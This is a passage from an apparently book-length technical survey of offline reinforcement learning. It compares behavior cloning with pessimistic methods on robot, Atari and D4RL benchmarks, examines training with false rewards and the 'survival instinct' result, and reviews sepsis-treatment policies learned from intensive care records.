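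Demonstrations from a human expert gave a different result. *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021), usually called the robomimic study after its software, compared plain cloning, cloning with a network that remembers earlier steps, CQL, and BCQ, which lets the policy choose only among actions that are likely under a model of the demonstrator. One experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task by controlling simulated robot arms remotely. Plain cloning matched or beat both offline methods on all five tasks. For placing a square nut on a rod, the success rates were 79 percent for plain cloning, 84 percent for cloning with memory, 50 percent for BCQ and 5 percent for CQL. For a task that ends with hanging up a tool, both offline methods scored 0.

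Kumar and colleagues knew of these results and argue that careful offline tuning is crucial. Differences in tuning may explain part of the gap, but their experiments don't include the robomimic tasks.

### Noisy expert data

The arm tasks also provide the best evidence on learning from noisy data. Kumar and colleagues ran a noisier version of the script, which opened or closed drawers only 40 to 50 percent of the time and grasped objects 70 percent of the time. CQL trained on 5,000 of these episodes succeeded 92, 90 and 86 percent of the time on the three tasks, in the order of the table above. The clone of the expert scored 33, 17 and 15 percent, and CQL did worse with expert data than with noisy data. They did not compare CQL with a clone of the noisy data, which would presumably have copied many of the failures.

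Here the learner did improve on its demonstrator, but it needed data from the demonstrator's failures to do so. Failures do little harm in a simulator, but a hospital couldn't ask its doctors to sometimes choose the wrong drug to make the data more informative.

For Atari, the expert data are a million steps from the end of an agent's online training. The noisy data replace half of these with steps from the start of its training, when it played almost at random. The last column shows one-step reinforcement learning, which improves on the demonstrator's policy only once. The scores are normalized.

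| Game | Clone, expert data | Tuned CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data | One-step, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 41 | 80 | 158 | 30 |
| Breakout | 76 | 95 | 87 | 26 |
| Enduro | 79 | 127 | 149 | 69 |
| Pong | 110 | 106 | 94 | 100 |
| Q\*bert | 121 | 99 | 89 | 106 |
| Seaquest | 63 | 85 | 125 | 23 |
| Space Invaders | 41 | 54 | 64 | 31 |

CQL with noisy data beats the expert's clone on five of the seven games, even though its training data contained half as much expert play. The clone scores higher on Pong and Q\*bert, where the one-step method also beats CQL. Kumar and colleagues attribute CQL's general advantage over the one-step method to stitching, which can require several rounds of policy improvement.

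They also say that the advantage over cloning grows with the length of the task, as the theory predicts. The evidence is thin. The gap is 59 points on the 40-step arm task and 71 on the 80-step one. Atari games run to 27,000 steps, but their scores are on a different scale, and cloning scores higher on two of the seven.

### Mixed data from people of different skill

Mandlekar and colleagues collected a second set of demonstrations from two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators. Each operator recorded 50 demonstrations per task, and the less skilled operators generally took longer to finish. The table shows each method's success rate, in percent, when trained on demonstrations from different pairs of operators.

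| Task | Operators | Clone | Clone with memory | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can into bin | Worse | 57 | 92 | 29 | 4 |
| Can into bin | Better | 83 | 99 | 62 | 21 |
| Can into bin | Both pairs | 76 | 100 | 48 | 21 |
| Nut onto rod | Worse | 22 | 39 | 5 | 0 |
| Nut onto rod | Better | 59 | 66 | 32 | 1 |
| Nut onto rod | Both pairs | 47 | 73 | 15 | 1 |

BCQ lost 14 points on one task and 17 on the other when the worse operators' 100 demonstrations were added to the better operators' 100, even though the extra data should do little harm to a method that uses rewards to distinguish good actions from bad ones. Behavior cloning with memory, which doesn't use rewards, did slightly better with the extra data. However, the rewards were not very informative. They marked only completion, so a clumsy success and a smooth one differed only in when the reward arrived.

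Mandlekar and colleagues built a simpler test in which the rewards clearly separated good demonstrations from bad ones. One operator recorded two demonstrations from each of 100 starting positions, one placing the can in the bin and one throwing it out. Behavior cloning doesn't use rewards, so it can't tell which of the two to copy. Yet plain cloning succeeded 64 percent of the time and cloning with memory 70 percent, compared with 45 percent for BCQ and 6 percent for CQL. IRIS, which combines learned values with memory, reached 75 percent.

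One possible reason for these results is that people don't choose each action from the current state alone. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, argue that human demonstrations are narrow, smooth and dependent on what came before, while the scripted policies in most benchmarks add random noise and often push actions to their limits. They trained clones on an unlimited stream of new data from scripts that imitate the human pattern. Even with unlimited data, clones that chose one action at a time from the current state failed almost completely, while clones that committed to 25 actions at once did well.

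BCQ and CQL choose one action at a time, without memory, so their losses to behavior cloning on human data may have little to do with pessimism. The lack of memory is probably also why ATAC's guarantee failed on human demonstrations. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because plain behavior cloning also lacks memory and still beat BCQ and CQL.

### Broad and random data

The predictions match the results best in small environments. Kumar and colleagues used ten-by-ten grids in which the agent has to get through gaps in walls without falling into lava, and moves in the wrong direction 10 percent of the time. When the expert's data had the same starting points as the test, cloning did best. When the starting points differed, pessimistic learning did much better, even though the expert's choices were optimal. Its advantage over cloning grew as the researchers replaced more of the expert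 data with random behavior.

Robomimic also includes broad machine-generated data, which Mandlekar and colleagues collected by saving an online learner at intervals and recording 300 episodes from each saved version. On these data, BCQ scored 91 percent at lifting a cube and 75 percent at moving a can, while plain behavior cloning scored 65 percent on both. CQL scored 64 and 1 percent on the same tasks. So even on data that are supposed to suit offline reinforcement learning, the result depends heavily on the algorithm.

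*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) measured how the performance of offline RL methods changes with the amount of data. It found that performance is often limited by policy extraction, the step that turns estimated values into a policy, rather than by poor value estimates. Another common limit is how well the policy handles states it meets only after training.

Policy extraction can keep a learned policy close to the behavior policy even when the value estimates are perfect. Suppose a doctor gives drug A to 97 percent of patients and drug C to 3 percent, and the critic's estimates of their recovery rates, 0.7 and 0.9, are exactly right. IQL's extraction step reweights the doctor's own frequencies, so with β = 10 the learned policy still gives drug A to 81 percent of patients. This deference comes from the extraction step, since the values have no uncertainty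 for pessimism to act on. An experiment that reports only scores can't distinguish it from caution about thin data.

The paper recommends extracting the policy by following the gradient of the estimated values, as TD3+BC does, and training the policy further with the value function at test time. It argues that, with both in place, the best way to improve an offline learner is to collect more high-coverage data. This agrees with the results on noisy data, where coverage mattered more than expert quality.

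### Slips and habits

Rewards in a log can help correct a demonstrator's random slips, but not an error she makes every time. When a doctor slips, she chooses badly in a state where she often chooses well, so the log also contains the better action and its outcomes, and an algorithm can use the rewards to tell which is better. But if she always gives drug A to patients with a rash when drug E would be better, her log has no rash patients who got drug E, so neither cloning nor pessimism will learn to prescribe it.

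Some mistakes can be corrected without rewards. If a doctor picks the wrong drug for 5 percent of patients, a policy that always makes her most common choice avoids those mistakes, while one that picks each drug as often as she does has less than a 2 percent chance of getting through 80 decisions without one. Rewards are needed when the better action is the less common one, or when the learner has to recover from a mistake.

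The noisy arm and Atari data test whether offline RL can correct slips, because the errors in them come from added randomness or from an agent that had barely started learning. CQL corrected these errors in most cases. The paired can demonstrations test the same ability with failures the operator made on purpose, and there CQL and BCQ failed badly. The evidence on slips is therefore mixed, with better results on machine-generated data.

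None of these experiments isolates systematic errors. The closest is the one that used data from only the two inexperienced operators, where every method did worse than with data from the experienced pair. It is unknown how much of this gap came from bad habits and how much from unsteady hands. A cleaner test would use a scripted demonstrator that always takes the same inferior route, then add a few episodes that take a better one.

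Pooling data from several operators can make one operator's habit correctable when another operator's data contain an alternative. The combined data from worse and better operators contained such alternatives, but BCQ did worse with the combined data than with the better operators' data alone, so having the better action in the data was not enough.

### Who sets the pessimism

Researchers often choose the penalty strength α separately for each dataset, which can make a method seem to adapt to the data when the researcher made the adjustment. Suppose drug A is truly best in the first ward and drug C in the second. By the earlier calculation, CQL chooses correctly in both wards for any α between about 0.011 and 0.06, so a single setting in that range does adapt to the data. At α = 0.1 it picks drug A in both wards, and at α = 0.005 it is right only in the second. A researcher who tried only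 0.1 and 0.005 and reported the better result for each ward would report the correct choice in both, although neither setting is right in both.

Kumar and colleagues mostly avoided tuning CQL with trial runs. For the maze and hand tasks, they tried seven values of α from 0.01 to 20 and chose the smallest one that kept the value estimates from diverging, which requires no trial runs. They also used trends in the estimated values to decide how to regularize the network. CQL's wins are more convincing because the competing methods had more help. The behavior cloning score is from the best checkpoint during training, and the one-step method's settings came from trial runs in the games.

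The settings still differ between kinds of task. The researchers took α = 0.1 for Atari and α = 1 for the arm from earlier papers on those tasks, and people with access to a simulator may have found those values by trial and error. In some cases, tuning also mattered more than the choice of method. It raised CQL's success rate in the medium maze from 21 to 56 percent, compared with 53 percent for behavior cloning.

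In robomimic, the main choice was which version of a policy to keep. On the low-dimensional tasks, Mandlekar and colleagues tested each policy 40 times during training, with 50 episodes each time, and reported the best result. This took 2,000 episodes per training run, and reporting the best result inflates the scores. A policy with a true success rate of 50 percent would reach about 65 percent in the best of 40 independent 50-episode tests. This might explain why plain behavior cloning scored 64 percent on the paired can data, where a faithful copy of the demonstrations should succeed about half the time.

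When the researchers instead kept the last version, or the one with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, performance fell by 10 to 100 percent. Later work confirms that a clone's error is a poor guide to its performance:

- Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, found that the error tracks performance on expert data but only weakly on data from weaker policies. (They had relabeled the actions in the weaker data using a policy from an offline learner.)
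- Park and Levine found that success generally held up or improved while the error on held-out data grew. The version with the lowest error did much worse than the final one.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, draws the practical conclusion that researchers have to supplement this measure with full attempts at the task.

Cloning therefore has its own selection problem, but it has no penalty to set. Kumar and colleagues cite Vladislav Kurenkov and Sergey Kolesnikov, who found that cloning is the better choice when researchers can run only a few trials. ATAC beats the behavior policy over a wide range of β, which is better evidence of adaptation than a single tuned score. The strongest evidence would come from fixing one setting in advance and using it on the same task with narrow, noisy and broad data.

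### Cloning first, rewards later

Most of the scores above date from 2021 and 2022 and come from CQL and BCQ, so they are a weak guide to newer offline methods. Robotics has meanwhile settled on cloning as the starting point, and Park and Levine describe large-scale robot control as based mainly on cloning and imitation. They also report that committing to several actions at once often helps less in many popular simulated benchmarks with generated data, including the manipulation tasks of the newer OGBench, than it does with real data. A win for offline learning on such a benchmark may not carry over to human demonstrations.

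In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) describe the standard practice in robotics and language as cloning a large set of demonstrations and then improving the clone by reinforcement learning with new trials. Their demonstrations have no rewards, so ordinary offline reinforcement learning cannot be applied to them.

A clone can be a poor starting point, because it may never take actions that the demonstrator takes only rarely. If a doctor gives drug C to one patient in 100, a log of 50 patients has a 61 percent chance of including nobody who got it. The clone then never prescribes drug C, so trials of the clone produce no evidence about it. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no number of such trials is enough to learn a near-optimal policy.

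Their remedy is to make the cloned policy's actions more varied where demonstrations are sparse, while keeping them close to the demonstrator's where data are plentiful. Where data are sparse, a pessimistic learner instead avoids whatever is missing from the log. Variety makes sense for a robot that will practice further, because it gains from trying actions the demonstrator might have taken, while avoidance makes sense for a policy that goes straight into use and has no chance to learn from its mistakes.

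## Experiments with wrong rewards

A log records both rewards and the states and actions the demonstrator visited. Replacing the rewards with false ones shows how much a pessimistic learner learns from the visits alone. In the first ward, suppose a clerk records every recovery as a failure and vice versa. The lower bounds become 0.23 for drug A, −0.22 for drug C and −0.78 for drug B. The LCB rule still selects drug A because its sample is so much larger. In the second ward, where drug C has 100 patients, the same mistake changes the rule's choice from drug C to drug A, with lower bounds of 0.06 and 0.23 respectively.

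When treatment takes many steps, the log also shows where each course of treatment led and where the record stops. Learners trained on such a log can do surprisingly well even when the rewards are wrong.

### Zero rewards on standard benchmarks

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) wanted to learn a reward from people's comparisons of short clips, but they first needed datasets on which the reward matters. To find them, they replaced every reward in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets, with zero or with the dataset's average reward. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the work, also describes this test.

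The table gives some of their results for advantage-weighted regression, the method IQL uses to extract its policy. The scores are averages over three runs and are not on a common scale.

| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, small | 104 | 57 | 55 |
| Maze, medium | 135 | 31 | 35 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 468 | 511 | 493 |
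| Hopper, medium | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 |
| Hopper, random | 123 | 130 | 29 |

False rewards reduced performance most in the mazes, where the data come from an agent traveling between random goals, so its behavior doesn't show which goal matters. They did not reduce performance on expert data in HalfCheetah. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between offline algorithms and behavior cloning. With zero rewards, every advantage is zero, so advantage-weighted regression becomes behavior cloning.

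This explanation covers only part of the table. The policy trained on expert HalfCheetah data scored about a ninth as much as the one trained on medium data, so it was far from expert level whichever reward was used. The average reward can also be informative. A Hopper episode ends when the robot falls, so a constant positive reward encourages the robot to stay upright. On random Hopper data, the constant reward did as well as the true one, while zero rewards reduced the score by three quarters.

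### Beating the demonstrator with false rewards

Cloning also can't explain a learner that does much better than its data. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found many such cases in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. (Li, Shi and colleagues, who proved the sample-size bounds discussed earlier, are a different team.) They used three kinds of false reward: zero everywhere, a random number between 0 and 1 for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed.

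They trained five kinds of learner:

- ATAC, which uses relative pessimism.
- PSPI, which uses absolute pessimism and comes from the work of Xie and co-authors on Bellman-consistent pessimism.
- IQL and CQL.
- Decision Transformer, a sequence model that predicts the next action from the last 20 steps and a target for the total reward. It has no pessimism.

The experiments used 15 D4RL datasets from three simulated robots and 15 datasets from Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks. The project trained about 16,000 agents, about 6,600 of them only to choose settings. The table gives ATAC's average scores over ten runs, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. Walker2d is a two-legged robot that, like Hopper, can fall. The medium-replay data mix many policies of different quality.

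| Dataset | Data | Clone | True reward | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker2d, medium | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 15 | 19 | 86 | 67 | 67 | 42 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
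| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 88 | 93 | 94 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

On medium Hopper data, ATAC scored twice as high as the demonstrator with any of the false rewards, and higher than it did with the true reward. With each false reward, it kept the robot upright for an average of at least 997 of 1,000 steps, compared with 808 with the true reward and 457 in the data.

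The Hopper task is to move forward quickly, and staying upright is only part of it. On random Hopper data, ATAC with reversed rewards stayed up for 959 steps, compared with 22 in the data, but scored only 31. A robot that stands still for a whole episode would score roughly the same, because Hopper's reward includes a bonus for every step upright. On the medium-replay data, PSPI stayed up for all 1,000 steps with zero, reversed and true rewards, but scored 32, 31 and 101 respectively. On this dataset, PSPI learned to balance without the true reward but needed it to learn to run.

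### A grid world with lava

Li and colleagues explain the effect with a small example. An agent on a five-by-five grid has 20 moves to reach a key without touching lava. The reward is 1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava, and −0.01 for any other move before reaching the key. Once at the key, the agent stays there without penalty. The log contains 500 episodes. In 100 of them the demonstrator takes the best route to the key, and in the other 400 it walks into the lava, which ends the episode.

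A clone that took the most common action in each state walked into the lava and scored −1.19. The researchers compared it with the pessimistic method of Jin, Yang and Wang, which plans backward from the last move. They gave any state or action missing from the log a value below the worst possible return. The pessimistic agent reached the key and scored 0.92, the best possible score, with the true reward and with all three false ones.

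The values show why the agent still goes to the key even though the reversed rewards are 1 for lava and −1 for the key. This example omits the penalty on counts, which it doesn't need, and assumes that the demonstrator hits the lava on its fourth move.

| Route | Ordinary moves | Lava or key | Afterward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lava | 3 × 0.01 | +1 | −2 (nothing recorded) | −0.97 |
| Key | 8 × 0.01 | −1 | 0 (stays at the key) | −0.92 |

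The log contains nothing after the lava, so the method assigns the lowest possible value there, −2 under its settings. The future recorded from the key has a higher value. If the method valued unrecorded states at 0 instead, the lava route would be worth 1.03 and the agent would take it. The algorithm of Rashidinejad and colleagues keeps its estimates at or above 0, so the effect depends on how low an algorithm's estimates can go.

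### The constrained problem

In general, Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves this problem:

maximize the value under the recorded reward, subject to never leaving the data support.

The algorithm contains no such constraint. The constraint follows from how pessimism treats unrecorded actions, in three steps.

1. The log doesn't determine the reward for an unrecorded action. Many reward functions agree with the log and differ elsewhere, and some of them give −R for anything unrecorded.
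2. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm finds a policy that does nearly as well as any policy covered by the data under all of these reward functions at once.
3. One of them is the recorded reward minus a large penalty for every step outside the data. A policy that often left the data would do badly under this function, so the algorithm's policy rarely leaves.

R must be larger when less time outside the data is allowed. Li and colleagues prove that ATAC, PSPI, the LCB version of value iteration, ARMOR and versions of MOReL and MOPO meet the requirement when their settings are pessimistic enough. They don't prove this for IQL or CQL. They call the resulting long-run incentive to stay in the data a "survival instinct".

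The constraint differs from behavior cloning because it covers the whole future trajectory. In the grid world, the cloned policy makes only moves that the demonstrator made, but together these moves lead to a state after which there is no data.

### When staying in the data is enough

Staying in the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Li and colleagues call data positively biased when this holds. To define this precisely, they choose a set of possible recorded rewards and solve the constrained problem for each one. The data are 1/ε-positively biased if every solution is within ε of the best policy under the true reward.

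Data from an optimal policy are infinitely biased, whatever the recorded reward, because the only way to stay within the data is to follow that policy. This supports what Shin and colleagues suspected about expert data. Data from bad demonstrators can also be positively biased if their worst episodes end early, as in the grid world. The researchers call this length bias. Most of the Hopper and Walker2d datasets have it because an episode ends when the robot falls, so longer episodes score higher.

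Data from a good demonstrator is not always positively biased. Suppose a doctor gives the right drug to 999 of every 1,000 patients and a harmful drug to the other one. A policy cloned from her data makes the same mistake once in 1,000 patients. A very large log contains many cases of the harmful drug, which puts it well inside the data support, so a pessimistic learner trained on reversed rewards could give it to everyone.

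Li and colleagues conclude that offline learning is "doubly robust", since it can succeed if either the reward is correct or the data are positively biased. The theorem does not account for how hard it may be to find a policy that stays within the data.

### Where the false rewards did harm

HalfCheetah tests the length-bias explanation because every episode lasts 1,000 steps. Without that bias, ATAC with false rewards scored within two points of the behavior-cloned policy on the medium and expert data.

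The medium-expert data contain two very different behaviors, and a policy can stay within the data by following either one. With reversed rewards, ATAC scored 41, PSPI 42, CQL 42 and IQL 38, close to the average score of 41 in the medium data alone. Reversing the rewards seems to have steered all four methods toward the weaker half of the demonstrations, as expected from the constrained problem.

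ATAC is guaranteed to do no worse than the behavior policy by the recorded reward. If the recorded reward is the true one reversed, this guarantee implies that the learned policy does no better than the behavior policy by the true reward. ATAC lost most of the protection from false rewards that it has at β = 0 when β was 0.1, the smallest value the researchers tried and the one they used on the medium-expert data. ATAC scored 41, while the data averaged 64.

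The medium-replay data of Hopper and Walker2d contain many ways to stay upright, so staying in the data does less to make a policy run. ATAC lost 19 to 54 points on these datasets with false rewards, though it still beat the clone easily. Li and colleagues conclude that more diverse data can hurt when the reward is unreliable. This contradicts the usual advice to collect data that are as varied as possible, which assumes that the reward is right.

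Three features of the experiments limit what they show about pessimism:

- Decision Transformer also did well without it. On Hopper medium-replay data with zero rewards, it scored 61 and the clone 27. Its target carries no information when every reward is zero, so it amounts to a clone with memory. Memory may explain the difference, as it seemed to in the robomimic study, and beating the demonstrator with false rewards is therefore weak evidence of pessimism unless the learner is known to be pessimistic.
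- As in the earlier ATAC experiments, the researchers chose the degree of pessimism by comparing true scores in the simulator, here separately for every dataset and every false reward. Choosing on two runs was also unreliable. PSPI's setting for one Hopper dataset scored 101 during selection and 59 in the final ten runs.
- CQL with zero rewards scored 2 on medium Walker2d data, compared with 81 with the true reward, but the reward was not the only thing that differed between the two runs. The researchers had also deleted the records of falls from the false-reward data. With the true reward and the falls deleted, CQL again scored 2. ATAC scored 86 in that test, about the same as before.

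### How an episode ends

The researchers deleted the falls because a learner normally treats the end of an episode as a known outcome worth 0 from then on. With reversed rewards, every good step earns a negative reward, so falling immediately would be an attractive way to end the penalties. Deleting the records of falls makes what follows a fall unknown. ATAC and PSPI allow value estimates as low as twice the negative total from receiving the worst reward forever, so a fall then gets a lower estimate than anything the robot could do while upright.

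The rewards in these runs were wrong, but the datasets still contained information about the task. Episodes were designed to end at a fall, and the researchers chose to have the learner treat a fall as unknown.

Li and colleagues made a similar decision for Meta-World. Each of its datasets has ten episodes from a scripted policy and 100 from a noisy version of the script. In the original environment, every episode lasts 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds, so the data have no bias in general. They changed the environment to end an episode at success and mark that ending as final. A failed episode runs out of time, and the learner has no data on what would have come next. A success then counts as a state where the arm can stay forever, like the key in the grid world.

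With these endings, the rewards made almost no difference to ATAC's average success rate over the 15 tasks, which was 73 percent with true rewards, 72 percent with zero rewards and 71 percent with reversed ones. The clone also averaged 71 percent. ATAC and the clone differed much more on individual tasks. With reversed rewards, ATAC succeeded 92 percent of the time at inserting a peg, compared with 58 percent for the clone, but 37 percent of the time at picking an object from a bin, compared with 72 percent for the clone.

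### Whose judgment the learner follows

In the grid world, the demonstrator chose the lava four times out of five, but the pessimistic learner never did. The learner avoided the lava because of the rule that ended recordings there, which may reflect the judgment of someone other than the demonstrator.

Suppose a junior doctor often raises doses too fast. Whenever a patient's blood pressure drops below a limit, a senior doctor takes over and the log stops recording that patient. A policy cloned from the junior doctor also raises doses too fast. A pessimistic learner that plans several days ahead avoids doing so, because those treatments lead to days the log doesn't cover. It would avoid them even if the recorded outcomes were wrong. In effect, it defers to the senior doctor, whose prescriptions don't appear in the data.

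However, the learner has no access to her reasons. If she took over interesting cases to teach students, the learner would avoid the treatments that led to those cases just as strongly. If the analyst recorded each takeover as an ordinary end of treatment worth 0, the learner might lose the warning altogether.

Under a false reward, the pessimistic learner inherited the demonstrator's tendency to stay in the region where the data continue, but it often made different choices from the demonstrator within that region.

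### When the data work against the reward

The same mechanism can make offline learning fail even with a correct reward. Li and colleagues warn that this will happen if the data is biased against what the user wants. Their evidence is theoretical, since their experiments use standard benchmarks rather than deliberately biased data.

Hospital records could easily have such a bias. Suppose patients go home as soon as they recover, usually on day three, and their records stop there, while patients who stay ill remain in the log for weeks. The reward is correct, 1 for recovery and 0 otherwise. If the analyst forgets to mark discharge as the end of the episode, a strongly pessimistic learner gives the days after discharge the worst possible value. With γ = 0.99 and ATAC's floor, that value is −200, which outweighs the reward of 1, so the learner would choose treatments that keep patients in the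 hospital.

Li and colleagues also warn that offline learners can pick up social biases in the data, such as gender or racial bias, and that relabeling the rewards can't easily remove them. For example, if a hospital has never offered an operation to women, the learner still avoids the operation for women however much an analyst raises the reward for their recovery, because no woman in the log had it. Changing this would require different data or a reason to believe that the men's results apply to women.

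### Safe data and safe behavior

The constrained problem also gives a safety result. If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within the data, then a sufficiently pessimistic learner with enough data will, with high probability, visit only safe states, whatever the recorded reward. The demonstrator doesn't have to be safe, since an analyst can remove the unsafe states from the data afterward. Li and colleagues see this as valuable where collecting bad examples would be unethical, such as harming patients to learn how to avoid harming them.

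Li and colleagues ran tests on 16 datasets that record a penalty when a simulated robot behaves unsafely. They deleted every penalized step and trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest. An agent counted as safe if its total penalty stayed below a set limit. ATAC was safe on 9 tasks and PSPI on 6. Choosing the best specialized safe-learning algorithm for each task produced a safe agent on 7. On four tasks that involve circling, ATAC's total penalty was about three to six times the limit, though its training data contained no unsafe steps. Other algorithms also struggled on those tasks, so Li and colleagues suspect that safe behavior is hard to learn from those datasets. They call the results preliminary.

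One possible cause of failure is the deletion itself. The theorem assumes that the next state in each record is a fair sample of what the action leads to. Suppose a drug damages the kidneys of 10 patients in 100. If the analyst deletes those ten records, the drug appears harmless in the other 90 and remains inside the data support. If she instead cuts the ten records off at the moment of damage, the data show that the drug leads to an unknown state 10 percent of the time, which gives the learner a reason to avoid it. Unsafe steps can therefore be removed safely only if the log still shows which actions led to them.

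The requirement that some safe policy can stay within the data is also hard to check on a ward. If every treatment for a very ill patient sometimes ends in an unsafe state, no policy meets the requirement and the theorem gives no assurance.

### False rewards as a control

Li and colleagues suggest that anyone evaluating an offline algorithm should also train it with false rewards, and they propose a measure of a dataset's bias:

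estimated bias = best score / (best score − lowest score with a false reward).

With 100 as the best score, the bias estimated from ATAC is about 12 for medium Hopper data and 1.7 for medium-expert HalfCheetah data. The bias counts as infinite when even the lowest score under false rewards is above 100, as with expert Hopper data.

Researchers who learn rewards from human preferences have taken up the idea, since a learned reward can't show its worth on data where any reward works:

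- *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs the same three false rewards on each of its datasets, on the grounds that a dataset on which they do well is unsuitable.
- *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) mainly avoids D4RL because of the "survival instinct issue" and uses another set of simulated tasks, with data collected without rewards.
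- *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports two reference scores for every task, one from IQL with true rewards and one from IQL with zero rewards.

These papers use the effect as a control and don't test why it occurs. The control's result also depends on the algorithm. With zero rewards on medium Walker2d data, ATAC scores 77, IQL 63 and CQL 2, so the dataset could look unsuitable to a researcher using ATAC but suitable to one using CQL.

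## What pessimistic policies learn from clinical records

Researchers who train policies on hospital records cannot measure a policy's true score, as researchers could in the robot experiments. The usual test case is sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs and often kills. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, and they differ widely in how much of each they give. Most studies use MIMIC, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital.

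### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues developed a policy on 17,083 intensive care stays and tested it on 79,073 stays from a separate database covering 128 hospitals. They sorted patients' measurements into 750 states and the doses of two drugs into five levels each, giving 25 possible treatments every four hours. The only reward came at the end, 100 for survival and −100 for death.

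The AI Clinician's value estimates include no penalty, but the researchers were pessimistic in two other ways. They let it choose only treatments that doctors gave fairly often in the same state. They also built 500 candidate policies and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound, which applies the LCB rule to whole policies.

On the test data, the chosen policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Ignoring discounting, these values correspond to death rates of about 8 percent and 22 percent. The policy recommended vasopressors 30 percent of the time, while doctors gave them 17 percent of the time, and it recommended less fluid on average. The doctors' vasopressor dose was very close to the recommended dose 58 percent of the time, and their fluid dose was very close 36 percent of the time.

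The "fairly often" restriction was loose. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019), the developers' later reply to critics, reports that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 percent of the time in only 513 of the 750 states. The training data contain roughly 260 decisions per state, so 5 percent is about 13 records, close to the 12 patients who got drug C in the first ward.

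### Scoring a policy on other people's decisions

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's value from decisions that someone else made. The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling, which gives each patient a weight

w = product over all decisions of π(a | s) / μ(a | s),

where π is the new policy, μ is the doctors' policy and a is what the doctor actually did. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. If π always recommends a single treatment, one disagreement sets a patient's weight to zero. Suppose a policy agrees with the doctors on 80 percent of decisions, independently each time. Over 13 decisions, only about 5 percent of patients would match it throughout.

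In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, counted how many MIMIC sepsis patients contributed to the estimate of a learned policy's value. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 had a nonzero weight. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for all patients, so the estimate came from a few unusually short stays. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

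Researchers summarize the problem as the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

which equals the number of patients when all weights are equal and approaches 1 when a single patient dominates. It can never exceed the number of patients with nonzero weights, so 25 was an upper limit.

The method also favors doing nothing. Under one of the estimators that Gottesman and colleagues tried, a policy that never treats anyone appeared to outperform all others, including the doctors. Only patients who never received either drug have nonzero weight under that policy, and they were the least ill. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed to the same result in the AI Clinician paper. They argued that a learned policy can look good by acting differently from the doctors in the hardest cases, because those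 patients' deaths then barely count. They also rebuilt the method on 5,366 patients who had received both drugs. Their version recommended no treatment for one patient whose blood pressure stayed below the recommended minimum for hours.

The developers replied that this was a different model trained on different patients, and that one patient proves little. They also said the AI Clinician can't be exploiting the bias toward untreated patients, since it recommends more vasopressors than doctors give. That answers the charge about withholding treatment but not the concern about sample size. They agreed that when the two policies differ, the method gives little basis for inferring which one is right.

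A common remedy is to evaluate a slightly different policy. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, trained BCQ on MIMIC-III and evaluated a mixture of 90 percent learned policy and 10 percent a clone of the doctors, so that no weight would be zero. If a doctor had a one-half chance of giving the recommended treatment, agreement multiplies a patient's weight by 1.9 and disagreement multiplies it by 0.1. Among 100 such patients, if one agrees throughout and the rest disagree once each, the effective sample size is about 30. The mixture makes the estimate steadier, but the evaluated policy defers to the doctors a tenth of the time by construction.

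### Conservative Q-learning in intensive care

Gottesman and colleagues noticed that policies trained without pessimism tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm chose an option doctors had rarely or never tried. Pessimism is meant to prevent this error.

*A Conservative Q-Learning approach for handling distribution shift in sepsis treatment strategies* (Kaushik, Kummetha and colleagues, 2022) tests CQL by adding its cloning term, with α = 0.1, to an earlier deep Q-learning system for MIMIC-III. The paper splits patients by an organ-failure score. In the sickest group, doctors gave high doses of vasopressors. The CQL policy also recommended high doses, and it matched the doctors more closely than the system without the cloning term did.

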